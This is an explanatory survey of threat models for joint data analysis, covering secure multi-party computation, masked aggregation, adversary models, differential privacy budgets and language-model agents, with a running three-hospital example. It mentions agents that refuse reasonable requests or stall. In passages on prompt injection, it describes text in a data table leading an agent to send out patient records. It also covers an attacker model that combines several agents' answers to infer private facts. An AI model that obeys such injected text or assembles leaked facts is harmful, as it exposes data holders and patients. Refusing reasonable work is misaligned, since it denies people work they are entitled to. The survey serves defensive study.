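# Threat models for multi-party data analysis: from honest-but-curious parties to malicious venues, compromised agents and contamination

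## Who takes part in a joint data analysis, and what is a threat model?

In a joint data analysis, several organisations compute one result from records that none of them will hand to the others. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have each treated patients who suffered the same rare reaction to a drug. Hospital A has 120 cases, B has 45 and C has 80. They want to learn only the total, 245, so no hospital should see another's patient records or learn its count.

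Sending all the files to one place, the obvious method, increases the number of copies of the data and the number of people who can access them, as *Multi-Party Secure Private Computing as a Service*, a paper on official statistics, points out. It also has the hospitals exchange records when they need only the sum.

Five roles recur in this kind of work:

| Role | What it does | In the hospital example |
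|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Contributes records | Hospitals A, B and C |
| Venue | Runs the analysis, or an agent, on its machines | Hospital A's data centre, or a cloud company |
| Coordinator | Sends out queries and combines the answers | A program at hospital A |
| Analyst | Asks the question and reads the answer | A drug-safety researcher at hospital A |
| Agent | Plans steps, calls tools and exchanges messages for a party, driven by a language model | An assistant program at each hospital |

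If hospital A also hosts the analysis, it fills all five roles here. For B and C, trusting hospital A then means believing that it reports its true count, that its administrators do not read what B and C send, that its researcher does not ask a series of questions chosen to isolate B's number, and that its agent does what A wants. Any one of these beliefs can be wrong while the others are right. It also makes little difference to hospital B whether the administrator who copies its data works for a hospital or a cloud company. Sorting threats by role is therefore more useful than sorting them by organisation.

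### The usual arrangements

In federated analytics, the records stay with the data holders. A coordinator turns the question into a task for each holder, each holder computes on its own machines, and only intermediate results travel back. In the simplest version, hospital B sends its count, 45, and the coordinator sees it. Additively homomorphic encryption can prevent this, because it lets anyone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them: enc(a) ⊕ enc(b) = enc(a + b), where ⊕ is an operation on the encrypted values. The coordinator combines three encrypted counts, and whoever has the key decrypts the total. The same key would also decrypt B's individual count, so the design must specify who holds it. Many systems also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much one patient's record can change the published figure.

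Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets the parties compute the result without revealing their inputs to one another. In the 1980s, Yao introduced the idea for two parties, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson for many (Lindell, *Secure Multiparty Computation (MPC)*, 2020). Computing a sum takes only simple arithmetic. Each hospital splits its count into three random shares whose sum, keeping only the last three digits, equals the count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals.

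| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 120 | 317 | 548 | 255 | 1120 |
| B's count, 45 | 702 | 91 | 252 | 1045 |
| C's count, 80 | 410 | 833 | 837 | 2080 |
| Subtotal, last three digits | 429 | 472 | 344 | 1245 |

Each hospital announces only its subtotal, and the subtotals give a total of 245. Hospital B has seen one share of A's count, 548, but that share is compatible with any count. Computing a sum this way takes few resources, but heavier work takes many more. *Secure Agents* (Khambhati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes MPC as orders of magnitude more resource-intensive than ordinary computation and impractical for data analytics and AI.

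A data clean room is a cloud service in which companies combine their data under rules about what anyone may compute and export. In *Data Clean Rooms* (2024), staff of the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, give the example of a newspaper and a grocery store that want to know whether the newspaper's subscribers bought an advertised product. The protection lies in the rules, which the FTC staff call constraints, and the customers must configure each of them. Clean-room services often start from a default that gives both parties full access to all the data. If the hospitals used one, they would upload their records and permit a single query, the count, and their privacy would depend on their having set that up correctly and on the operator. Khambhati and colleagues object that clean rooms also restrict what their users can compute. In their own system, Flexroom, the parties use MPC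 only to control a shared identity that gives orders to cloud services, while the computation itself runs in the cloud at normal speed. (The "agent" of their title is that shared identity, and has nothing to do with language models.)

The remaining arrangement uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest which program is running. The hospitals would check the attestation, send their encrypted records only to that program, and receive the total. They would have to trust the chip and the program instead of the operator.

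### What agents add

None of these arrangements needs a language model, but most people with a question cannot translate it into the right operations, so agents are used to do it for them. *LAFA* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this task built on top of federated analytics. An analyst might ask for the average salary at a university and for the difference between professors and PhD students. One planning agent splits the question into simple sub-questions. Another turns each sub-question into a graph of operations, using stored templates that follow the order preprocessing, encryption, aggregation, noise, decryption, postprocessing. An optimising agent merges the graphs so that the system does not collect and encrypt the same salaries twice, and an answering agent puts the result into words.

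Ji and colleagues tested LAFA with GPT-4 on two sets of 20 machine-written questions. It produced a complete and valid plan for 100% of the questions in one set and 95% in the other. A single prompt with a worked example succeeded on 75% and 60%, and the same prompt without the example on 15% and 10%. Without its templates, LAFA's success rate fell to zero. The sample is small and GPT-4 is an old model, so the gaps may well be narrower today. The drop to zero is more informative because it shows how much the correct order of the privacy steps depended on the text given to the planner.

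Ji and colleagues assume that LAFA's clients, which hold the data, and its server are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see. They also assume that the server sees only encrypted or noise-protected aggregates. Under these assumptions, LAFA inherits the guarantees of the underlying federated system. But the assumptions do not separately mention the agents, which run on the server and write the plan. A guarantee about encryption and noise applies to a plan that includes those steps in the right places. The experiments did not test whether the agents would write such a plan when somebody is trying to make them write a different one.

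*Federated KPI Aggregation with Local Privacy Constraints and Coordinated OLAP Roll-Ups* (Härer, 2026) gives agents much less to decide. It deals with business reporting, where several sites, each with its own data warehouse, combine key performance indicators (KPIs) such as revenue by city and customer age. A site may release a figure for a group only if the group has enough records. If every site withholds its small groups, the combined figure is too low, so the agents look for a coarser grouping that all sites can accept. In the paper's worked example, the smallest group at one site has 4 records when grouped by city and exact age, below the threshold of 10, but 14 when grouped by region and decade of age.

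The coordinator agent proposes groupings from fine to coarse, and each site's agent replies that the proposal is safe, unsafe or unsupported. Ordinary code runs the check behind the reply. Site i accepts a grouping only if the smallest non-empty group at that site has at least max(k, kᵢ) records, where k is the federation-wide threshold and kᵢ is the site's own. The site never has to disclose kᵢ, and it runs the check again just before it releases its count, sum and sum of squares. A misbehaving agent can waste time, refuse reasonable requests or settle on a needlessly coarse grouping, but it cannot lower the threshold unless it can alter the code or its settings.

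In a prototype with four sites and synthetic data, suppressing small groups separately at each site, with a threshold of 20, kept 78.3% of the records and put the sums off by 21.6% on average. The coordinated method kept every record but made the groups coarser. Härer measured this with a deterministic test program and no language model, so the figures support the method but don't show how real agents would behave. His rule also hides only small groups of records. The coordinator still receives each site's own figures, which are what the three hospitals want to protect. With a threshold of 10, for example, hospital B would release its figure of 45.

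Even a narrow agent handles more than a final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue in *Agents That Know Too Much* that an agent working with data has no single place to enforce privacy, whereas a plain chatbot can enforce it in the answer it is about to give. The agent draws on many sources at once and leaves sensitive material in queries, retrieved rows and the inputs it passes to tools. It may store something in memory in one session and bring it up in another, for a different user, and it often holds wider permissions than the task requires. Redacting more at each of these points makes the answers less useful, so someone has to keep balancing privacy against usefulness. Hospital A can therefore learn very little about what its agent sent to B and C by inspecting the number 245 before it goes out.

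### The parts of a threat model

We can judge whether any of these systems is secure only after specifying the threats it should withstand. A threat model is a statement of what a system should protect, who may attack it, what the attacker can do, and what the designers assume to be safe.

Assets are the things to protect. For the hospitals, they are the patient records, the three separate counts and a correct total. Leaving one out changes the assessment of a design. For example, Härer's system does well if only small groups of patients need protection but fails if the counts do too.

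The adversary is whoever attacks, and it helps to name their role in the analysis because that role largely determines their powers. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes four powers over a system built on a generative model: control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources that the model will read while it runs, and control of the model itself. A dishonest analyst can send queries. Hospital B controls resources read by any agent that opens B's files, and a venue that hosts the model can have all four powers. The adversary's knowledge of the system also matters. The goals NIST lists are disrupting the service, making it produce wrong output, extracting private information, and getting round restrictions on its use.

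The last part of a threat model is the trusted components, which the designers assume the attacker cannot compromise. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), which tried 14 attack techniques on six data agents, assumes that the adversary cannot modify the model's weights, the system's code, its data-handling policies or the database software. This is reasonable for a dishonest analyst or a hospital that supplies a doctored file, but not for the operator of the machines, who can change the code and the policies. Results obtained under this assumption therefore don't show whether a system is safe from its operator.

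Confidentiality and correctness are easily confused, but either goal can fail without the other. If hospital B enters 450 instead of 45, the hospitals publish a total of 650, which is useless even though no hospital's count has leaked. A coordinator who reports the correct total of 245 but keeps a note of B's 45 has breached B's confidentiality. Encryption does much to protect confidentiality, but it cannot establish that B's number was true.

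Cryptographers call a party corrupted when the adversary controls it. A hospital is corrupted in this sense if an intruder has taken over its server, even if all its staff are honest. A corrupted party may be honest-but-curious, or it may be malicious, free to deviate from the protocol in any way. A covert party falls between the two, as it is willing to cheat unless the chance of being caught is high enough. Corruption can also begin partway through a computation, and some models allow a corrupted party to recover.

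Collusion means that corrupted parties pool what they know. If A and B compare their shares of C's count, 410 and 833, they learn nothing, because the third share is missing. But if they subtract their own counts from the published total, they get C's count, 80. No protocol can prevent this, because the total is what the hospitals asked for. Where pooling would break the protection, designers set a limit on how many parties may collude. *Multi-Party Secure Private Computing as a Service* requires that no single entity be able to take control of the process, and splits control among several processing parties. The split helps only to the extent that these parties are independent, so two subsidiaries of the same cloud company should probably be counted as one party.

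Agents make it harder to say who is corrupted, mainly because of prompt injection. Prompt injection is text in data or messages that a model treats as an instruction, although its author had no right to instruct the model. This is possible because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A sentence in the comments column of hospital B's table could therefore lead hospital A's agent to send out A's patient records, even while hospital A itself follows every rule it agreed to.

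## What does "honest-but-curious" guarantee, and what does it leave out?

An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) hospital follows the protocol, but it keeps every message it receives and may analyse them for as long as it likes. LAFA and many other systems for joint analysis assume this behaviour because the assumption allows fast protocols and precise proofs of what each party learns. The proofs stop applying once a party departs from the protocol, and a single false statement can be enough to expose a hospital's count.

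### A sum hidden by masks

Suppose the three hospitals hire an outside company as coordinator. It should learn the total, 245, but not the hospitals' individual counts of 120, 45 and 80. As before, all calculations keep only the last three digits (arithmetic modulo 1000).

Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B choose 300, A and C choose 550, and B and C choose 700. Within each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it.

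| Hospital | Count | Masks | Message to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | + 300 + 550 | 970 |
| B | 45 | − 300 + 700 | 445 |
| C | 80 | − 550 − 700 | 830 |
| Sum | 245 | 0 | 2245, which becomes 245 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel when the coordinator sums the messages. No single message reveals a count. For example, Hospital C would also have sent 830 if it had 81 cases and its mask with B were 701.

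### The simulation definition

Cryptographers prove that the coordinator learns only the total by showing that it could have made up the messages itself. A party's view consists of its input, its random choices and all the messages it receives. A protocol is private against honest-but-curious parties if an efficient program, the simulator, can generate a party's view from that party's own input and output alone. Bar-Ilan University's lecture slides *Secure Computation and Efficiency* (2011) define privacy this way. If a party can produce its view without the other parties' data, it can learn nothing about those data from the view beyond what the output already reveals.

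In symbols, let x = (x₁, …, xₘ) be the inputs of m parties and f the function they want to compute. Let I be the set of corrupted parties, x_I their inputs and f_I(x) their outputs. A protocol π is private if there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every x,

S(x_I, f_I(x)) ≈ view_I^π(x).

The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage. Both sides are probability distributions, because the parties make random choices. If the output of f is random, the comparison must also include the honest parties' outputs.

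A simulator for the coordinator receives the total, 245, picks two random numbers, say 112 and 608, and chooses the third, 525, so that the three add up to 245 modulo 1000. The real messages have exactly the same distribution, since any two of them are uniformly random and the total determines the third. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) states this as a lemma for any number of participants.

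The definition also covers collusion. If hospital A helps the coordinator, they can remove A's masks from the other two messages, which leaves 745 for B and 380 for C. The mask between B and C still hides both counts, so A and the coordinator learn only the sum of the two counts, 125. A could have calculated that by subtracting its own count from the published total. The simulator can therefore reproduce what A and the coordinator see, and the protocol counts as private. The definition does not cover whether 245 was safe to publish.

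This guarantee is useful even among organisations that trust one another. An employee of the coordinator who reads the stored messages a month later, or a thief who copies them, learns no more than the total. But Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, consider it weak. In their view, the honest-but-curious model mainly describes inadvertent leakage and suits only parties that essentially trust each other.

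### One lie by the coordinator

Servers crash, so the hospitals need a way to finish if one of them drops out. If C disappears after agreeing on its masks, the messages from A and B still contain the masks 550 and 700, which nothing cancels. The obvious repair is for the coordinator to announce the dropout and ask A and B for the masks they share with C. It can then subtract them to get 970 + 445 − 550 − 700 = 165, the correct total for A and B.

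Now suppose the coordinator departs from the protocol only once, by falsely saying that C has dropped out after C's message has arrived. A and B follow the protocol and send 550 and 700. The coordinator adds both numbers to C's message, gets 830 + 550 + 700 = 2080, and keeps the last three digits, which give C's count of 80. It can then add 80 to 165 and announce the correct total, so that none of the hospitals notices anything wrong.

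Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the repair can also fail by accident. If C is merely slow, its message may arrive after A and B have revealed the masks. An honest coordinator then has enough information to calculate C's count. A proof that ignores late messages would not cover this case, so even the honest-but-curious guarantee depends on how well the model describes the network.

### How secure aggregation answers the lie

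Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol for federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model without uploading their data. The server needs only the sum of the phones' updates. Because phones often drop out and the server relays all messages between them, it has many opportunities to misreport which phones are still connected.

The proposed solution adds a second mask. In the hospital example, C picks a private mask, say 260, adds it to its message, and sends 90 instead of 830. Before sending the message, C splits both the private mask and the key used to derive the masks it has in common with other hospitals into secret shares, which it distributes. Any t shares of a secret are enough to reconstruct it, while fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

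The coordinator must then report each hospital as either present or dropped out. If it reports that C has dropped out, the others send their shares of C's key. If it reports that C is present, they send their shares of C's private mask. An honest hospital never sends both kinds of share for the same hospital. When the coordinator repeats its earlier lie, it can work out 550 and 700, but it gets only 90 + 550 + 700 = 1340, which is 340 modulo 1000. This is C's count plus 260, a number the coordinator does not know.

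A dishonest server could still tell some participants that C has dropped out and others that C is present, to try to collect both secrets. The version of the protocol for dishonest servers adds a consistency check. Each participant signs the list of survivors it has received, and reveals its shares only after seeing at least t valid signatures on the same list. Honest participants sign only one list, but corrupted participants can sign two, so if c of the n participants are corrupted, two conflicting lists can receive at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c signatures in total. The attack needs t signatures on each list, so it is impossible when 2t > n + c, which is the condition in the protocol's privacy theorem.

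With ten participants and a dishonest server, t = 6 is enough if no participant colludes with the server. If three do, t must be at least 7. For our three hospitals, one colluding hospital raises the required t to 3, so no hospital can drop out.

The signatures help only if participants know whose they are. Otherwise the server could pose to hospital C as every other participant, receive all of C's shares and recover C's count. Bonawitz and colleagues rule this out with a public key infrastructure, a trusted way of linking each signing key to a participant, or by assuming that the server behaves honestly when it first passes on the participants' keys.

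Even with these additions, the proof covers only the privacy of honest participants' data. A dishonest participant can send double its real value, or send malformed messages to make the run fail. Bonawitz and colleagues leave detecting such abuse to future work.

### Security against malicious parties

A designer who tries to block lies one at a time may miss one, so the malicious model lets corrupted parties do anything an efficient program can do. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, a proof of semi-honest security has to deal only with the program the protocol prescribes, while a proof of malicious security must deal with every possible program.

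*Security against Malicious Adversaries* (Lindell, 2015) gives an example of a deviation that nobody can detect in oblivious transfer, a building block of many MPC protocols. A sender holds two values, and a receiver should obtain one of them without the sender learning which. In the protocol Lindell discusses, the receiver sends two public values and should know the secret belonging to only one. If the receiver constructs them so that it knows both secrets, it can read both of the sender's values, and its messages still look normal to the sender.

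Simulating a view from a party's "own input" no longer works as a definition here. The Bar-Ilan slides note that inputs are well defined because semi-honest parties follow the protocol. A malicious party may send messages that correspond to no input at all, or to a different input from the one on its disk. Cryptographers therefore compare the real protocol with an ideal world in which a perfectly trustworthy third party does the calculation. Aumann and Lindell describe the ideal world as follows:

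1. Each honest party sends its true input to the trusted party. A corrupted party may send its true input, a different input of the same length, or a message that stops the run.
2. The trusted party computes the function and gives the corrupted parties their outputs first.
3. The attacker decides whether the honest parties receive theirs.
4. Each honest party outputs what the trusted party has sent it. The attacker outputs anything it can calculate from what it knows.

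A protocol π securely computes f if every efficient attacker 𝒜 on the real protocol has an efficient counterpart S in the ideal world, such that

IDEAL_{f,S(z),I}(x, n) ≈ REAL_{π,𝒜(z),I}(x, n).

Here x again stands for the inputs and I for the corrupted parties. z stands for anything the attacker knew beforehand, and n is the security parameter, which sets quantities such as key length. Each side contains the attacker's output and the outputs of all honest parties. Under this definition, an attacker can do no more harm in the real protocol than it could with the trusted party.

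The definition covers correctness as well as privacy because the comparison includes the honest parties' outputs. It also prevents a party from making its input depend on another party's. Suppose the bidders in a sealed auction encrypt their bids with the additively homomorphic encryption described earlier. A cheating bidder could not read a rival's bid of 500, but could add an encrypted 1 to it and submit 501. A secure protocol must prevent this, because it is impossible in the ideal world, where bidders send their bids privately to the trusted party.

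According to the Illinois notes, general methods called compilers can turn a semi-honest protocol into one that is secure against malicious parties, so designers don't always have to start again. This is one reason to keep studying the weaker definition.

### Security against covert parties

Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert party because they think many companies and governments may be dishonest but can't risk the embarrassment of exposure.

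Aumann and Lindell require a protocol that is secure against covert attackers to detect cheating and announce the culprit. The deterrence factor ε, a number above 0 and at most 1, specifies how reliably it must do so. They reject defining a covert attacker as one whose messages look like those of an honest party. Suppose a party must send a random bit but always sends 1. It deviates from the protocol, but an honest party also sends 1 half the time, so a single run can't prove that it cheated.

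The "explicit cheat" definition lets the attacker in the ideal world send the trusted party a cheat instruction and receive all the honest parties' inputs in return. With probability ε, the trusted party then tells every honest party who cheated. Otherwise the attacker goes undetected and may also choose the honest parties' outputs. A stronger version gives the attacker the inputs only if it escapes detection, so an attacker that is caught gains nothing. As ε approaches 1, the stronger version becomes equivalent to malicious security in which the attacker may abort.

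The probability that the protocol accuses an honest party must also be negligible, and all honest parties must name the same culprit. Otherwise a cheat could blame the accusation on a fault in the protocol. The basic definitions allow a protocol to treat a party that stops halfway as a cheat, so a party that merely crashes could be accused.

Zhang and Zhao (2005), in *Distributed Privacy Preserving Information Sharing*, had earlier argued that the semi-honest assumption substantially underestimates real adversaries. They classify attackers by their goals. A weakly malicious party cheats only if the others will be unable to prove it cheated and the joint analysis will still succeed. A strongly malicious party is willing to ruin the analysis to get the data. Zhang and Zhao favour this approach because designers can often judge whether an organisation needs the result, but can hardly know whether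 it is able to alter its software or database. That seems right for hospitals studying a drug reaction, but it applies less well to an intruder who has taken over a hospital's server and has no interest in the study.

### How many parties are corrupted, and when

A security claim also needs a limit on collusion. Alexandru and Pappas (2020), in *Private Weighted Sum Aggregation*, study an aggregator that collects a sum from M data holders. They require privacy to hold even if the aggregator colludes with up to M − 2 of them. With M − 1, it could subtract their contributions from the sum to find the last one, just as A and B can work out C's count from the total. Privacy can still hold if M − 1 data holders collude without the aggregator, because they don't know the sum.

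A higher collusion limit can make a system easier to disrupt. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) presents software with a mode in which every site holds a share of the decryption key and all sites must help to decrypt. No smaller group can decrypt anything, but any one site can stop the others from getting a result. With secure aggregation, the designer can set t to trade some protection from collusion for tolerance of dropouts.

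Threat models also differ in when the corrupted parties are chosen. Under static corruption, which Aumann and Lindell use throughout, the set of corrupted parties is fixed before the run starts. An adaptive attacker may watch the run and then decide whom to corrupt.

Suppose a network of 1,000 clinics draws five at random to hold the shares of a key, and an intruder can break into five clinics. If the intruder must choose before the draw, the chance of picking the right five is about one in 8 trillion. An intruder who can wait for the draw breaks into those five. A security proof that assumes static corruption covers only the first case. An agent that reads a doctored file halfway through an analysis is closer to the second, since nobody was corrupted at the start.

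### The attacks outside the assumption

The honest-but-curious model excludes all the attacks in the table below, although some require only typing a wrong number. The last column shows what changes if the parties use an MPC protocol proven secure against malicious parties.

| Step | Attack | Example | Does malicious-secure MPC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Invented participants | The coordinator poses as A and B when dealing with C | Only if parties can verify identities |
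| Providing data | False or chosen input | B enters 450 instead of 45 | No |
| Computing | Altered computation | A receiver in oblivious transfer prepares two secrets instead of one | Yes |
| Exchanging messages | Different messages to different parties | The coordinator tells A that C has dropped out and tells B that C is present | Yes, given a reliable broadcast or verified signatures |
| Exchanging messages | Replay | Someone resends set-up messages from last month | Yes, if messages are tied to their run and round |
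| Delivering the result | Selective abort | C sees the total, then stops the run before A and B do | Not in general without an honest majority |
| Any | Corruption during the run | An intruder takes over B's server halfway through | Only if the proof covers adaptive corruption |

The conditions in the last column come from the model used in the security proof. Aumann and Lindell's basic model includes authenticated channels, on which an attacker can read messages but not change them. It also includes a broadcast channel or a public key infrastructure. A hospital that installs a malicious-secure protocol without setting these up properly does not get the proven security.

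False inputs are different, because the ideal world allows them. The trusted party cannot know that B treated 45 patients, so if B submits 450, a protocol that returns the inflated total is still correct, in the sense that it applies the right function to whatever the parties submit. B could attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing the number. A proof that the count lies between 0 and 200 would rule out 450 but not 54. To catch 54, somebody has to compare the submission with B's records.

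A party can also submit false inputs to learn about another party's data. Zhang and Zhao consider two organisations that compute which entries their databases have in common. If one fills its database with guesses, it learns from the legitimate result which guesses were right, even if the cryptography has no flaws.

The ideal world includes selective abort because protocols cannot always prevent it. When most of the parties may be corrupted, no general method can guarantee that everybody receives the output, or that the attacker doesn't receive it first. Many protocols at least let the honest parties identify who stopped the run, so hospitals A and B can complain to that party.

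Replay is dangerous for masked sums because each mask is safe to use only once. Alexandru and Pappas warn that if data holders reuse their masks, the aggregator learns the differences between their contributions over time. Suppose C has 83 cases next month and uses the same masks, and so sends 833 instead of 830. The coordinator still doesn't know C's count, but it knows that C has three more cases. A protocol that reuses masks by design reveals this difference to an honest-but-curious coordinator. If the protocol calls for fresh masks, an attacker may try to make the hospitals reuse old ones by replaying the messages from which the masks are derived.

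### Why malicious security does not automatically include semi-honest security

A protocol that withstands malicious parties does not necessarily withstand honest-but-curious ones, though one would expect it to. Hazay and Lindell (2010) explain in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* that this is because of a technicality in the definitions.

An exercise from the University of Illinois contains a simple counterexample. In hospital terms, hospital A holds a bit x₀, which is 1 if a particular patient had the drug reaction there, and hospital B holds a similar bit x₁. B should learn only whether both bits are 1, written x₀ ∧ x₁, and A should learn nothing. In the protocol, A sends x₀ to B, and B computes x₀ ∧ x₁.

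The protocol fails the semi-honest definition. If B's bit is 0, the answer is 0 whatever A's bit is, so B should learn nothing about A's patient, but B reads A's bit. No simulator could generate that message from B's input of 0 and output of 0, because these contain no information about x₀.

Yet the same protocol satisfies the malicious definition. In the ideal world, a malicious B may submit 1 to the trusted party even if its real bit is 0. The answer is then x₀ ∧ 1, which equals x₀, so B can learn A's bit in the ideal world too, and the real protocol reveals nothing extra. Being able to lie about inputs strengthens the attacker, but it also strengthens the simulator, which only has to reproduce in the ideal world what the attacker can achieve in the real one.

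Hazay and Lindell resolve this by letting the semi-honest party change its input before the run and follow the protocol from then on. Malicious security implies security against this party, which Aumann and Lindell call augmented semi-honest. In the counterexample, though, if hospital B honestly submits 0 and an employee later reads the log, the employee learns A's bit, and the proof of malicious security does not rule this out. A threat model that includes both cheats and curious employees therefore calls for proofs of both malicious and semi-honest security, or a check that B could not learn more by lying about its input than by telling the truth.

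### What current systems assume

Narasimhan's two packages for the statistical language R let several sites fit a model together by sending encrypted contributions, which an aggregator adds up. He assumes honest-but-curious parties and writes, "We do not detect deviations." A site can encrypt a false contribution. It can also supply a malformed piece of the decryption, which corrupts the result without an error message.

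A malicious-secure MPC protocol would have to catch the malformed decryption, but it would still allow the false contribution. Narasimhan notes that defending against deviations requires verifiable decryption and committed key generation, which his packages do not provide. They do reject a reply that is not an encrypted value or that comes from the wrong key. These checks catch some mistakes, but not a party encrypting 450 instead of 45.

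In the simpler mode, the aggregator must be trusted to keep the data private because it holds the decryption key. The software decrypts only the total, but nothing in the cryptography stops the aggregator from decrypting each site's contribution. Splitting the key among the parties removes this ability. However, all the published examples run every site inside a single R process, where one site's code can access the others' key shares. The examples demonstrate the calculations, but they don't isolate the parties from one another. That requires deploying the sites separately and securing the connections between them.

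*Efficient and Secure Range Counting over Distributed Geographic Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to count the distinct records in an area, such as infection cases held by several hospitals, without revealing the area to the data holders. It assumes that the querying user, the aggregator and the data holders are all honest-but-curious. The aggregator may collude with data holders, but the user may not collude with anyone, because the user holds the decryption key and could decrypt intermediate results that a partner passes on.

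The design lets one of the data holders act as aggregator, which is risky if the user works for the same organisation. In the original hospital example, A's researcher asks the question and A's program coordinates the analysis, so the separation the proof depends on would not exist. The hospitals would have to notice this themselves, because the protocol runs the same way with or without that separation.

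Shams Saryazd and Gandomi (2026) assume even more in *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their system, a language model answers questions using documents held by several organisations. A coordinator uses a profile of each organisation's documents to choose which organisations receive a question, so that it doesn't go to all of them. Shams Saryazd and Gandomi assume that the coordinator is honest-but-curious and that the data holders are completely honest. They acknowledge that a data holder could advertise a misleading profile, attract questions and return poisoned evidence. The coordinator lowers the score of data holders whose documents prove unhelpful, but Shams Saryazd and Gandomi do not claim that this defends against malicious data holders, and they did not test whether it does.

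Alexandru and Pappas give two reasons for assuming that parties are honest but curious. The aggregator wants a correct result, and in applications such as pricing, participants would face a fine for cheating. The first reason supports trust in the correctness of the result much better than trust in confidentiality, since the coordinator that lied about hospital C still obtained and published the right total. The second reason describes a covert party, which behaves well because it fears detection. The fine works only if the system detects the cheating and identifies the cheater, and an honest-but-curious proof requires neither.

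## What leaks when every party follows the rules?

The masked sum hides each hospital's count from the coordinator, but the total still reveals information about the counts. When the hospitals announce 245, hospital B subtracts its own 45 and learns that A and C have 200 cases between them. If B and C pool their counts, they learn A's count, 120. Nobody has broken a rule, and the security proof still holds, because it covers only how the hospitals compute the total. The hospitals must decide separately whether the total is safe to release.

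### Two totals that expose one patient

Suppose hospital A's researcher asks for the number of cases and gets 245. She then asks for the number excluding women born in 1931 who live in a certain village, and gets 244. If she knows that only one of the hospitals' patients fits that description, she learns that this woman had the drug reaction. This is called differencing. A minimum group size, such as the one in Härer's reporting system, would not prevent it, because both groups contain more than 240 patients. The hospitals would have to notice that the second question overlaps with the first, and an attacker can hide the overlap by combining several totals.

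Differential privacy takes a different approach and adds random noise to every answer. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the program that answers the query, including the noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits the ratio of the two probabilities in both directions. If ε is small, any answer is almost as likely without the woman's record as with it, so the answer reveals little about her.

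One patient can change a count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published figure is off by 2 on average. Changing the true count from 244 to 245 changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the researcher already knows about every other patient and considers it equally likely that the woman did or did not have the reaction, one noisy answer can make the researcher at most 62% confident that the woman had it.

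More answers weaken this protection. If the program draws fresh noise for each query, the probabilities multiply, so factors of e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ combine to e^(ε₁+ε₂). The ε values add, and k queries at ε each give a total of kε. This rule, known as basic composition, also holds if each question depends on earlier answers. Twenty queries at ε = 0.5 give a total of 10, which raises the factor from 1.65 to about 22,000 and the limit on the researcher's confidence to 99.995%. That limit is a worst case. If she asks for the same count 20 times and checks whether the average is closer to 245 or 244, she will be right about 79% of the time, compared with 61% after a single answer. More refined accounting can lower the total ε for a long series of queries, but it leaves a small probability that the limit fails.

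Noise on this scale protects individual patients but not hospitals. B can still subtract 45 from a total that is off by about 2 and learn that A and C together have roughly 200 cases. If a hospital's count could range from 0 to 200, hiding it at the same ε would take noise averaging 400 in magnitude, making a total of 245 meaningless. The hospitals therefore have to specify whether they want to protect patients, their own counts, or both.

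### One budget for all the questions

A system sets a total ε, called the privacy budget, and refuses further queries once earlier ones have used it up. A researcher working by hand might send three queries in an afternoon, but an agent can easily send 20 for a single request, because it may check that the data exist, ask for the total, split it by age and by sex, retry after an error, and ask again when a number looks odd. If each query started with a fresh budget, the system would count only 0.5 against each one, although the 20 queries together use 10. The agent therefore needs one budget for the whole session, and later sessions on the same patients have to draw on what is left.

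Repeating a stored answer to an identical question adds no privacy loss, and a single query that counts the cases in every age band adds only 0.5 in total, because each patient belongs to one band. But an agent that rephrases its question will get fresh noise unless the system recognises both versions as the same query.

Separate budgets for separate recipients have a similar weakness. If researchers at A and C each have a budget of 5, their pooled answers can cause a patient a privacy loss of 10. A contract could forbid human researchers to pool answers, but agents exchange results as part of their normal work. It is safer to charge all queries about a patient's record to one account, and to have ordinary code maintain that account so that no agent can change it. But a careless agent at one hospital can then spend the budget the others were counting on.

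### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

Differential privacy suits statistics, but agents also exchange individual facts, such as who bought what, and noise would make many of these useless. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies what an attacker can learn by combining such facts. In its main example, one agent's table links customer numbers to names, another's links customer numbers to purchases, and a third agent has insurance claims. No table contains anything sensitive by itself, but an attacker who questions all three agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and is probably checking himself for heart trouble.

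Patil and colleagues built 119 synthetic scenarios in which the answer could be found only by combining several agents' tables. They included harmless targets as well as sensitive ones, because an agent that refused every question would protect all secrets but be useless. The language model Qwen3-32B played the attacker and questioned the agents one at a time. It was given a correct plan of what to ask, so the experiment estimates how much leaks to an attacker who knows what to look for, not how often an attacker would find a working plan alone.

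Patil and colleagues counted a secret as protected if the attacker completely failed to infer it, and counted a harmless task as completed if the questioner reached the right answer. A stricter measure required both outcomes in a matched pair of scenarios. They also checked whether each step of the plan had returned the correct value, because an attacker can collect all the pieces and still draw the wrong conclusion.

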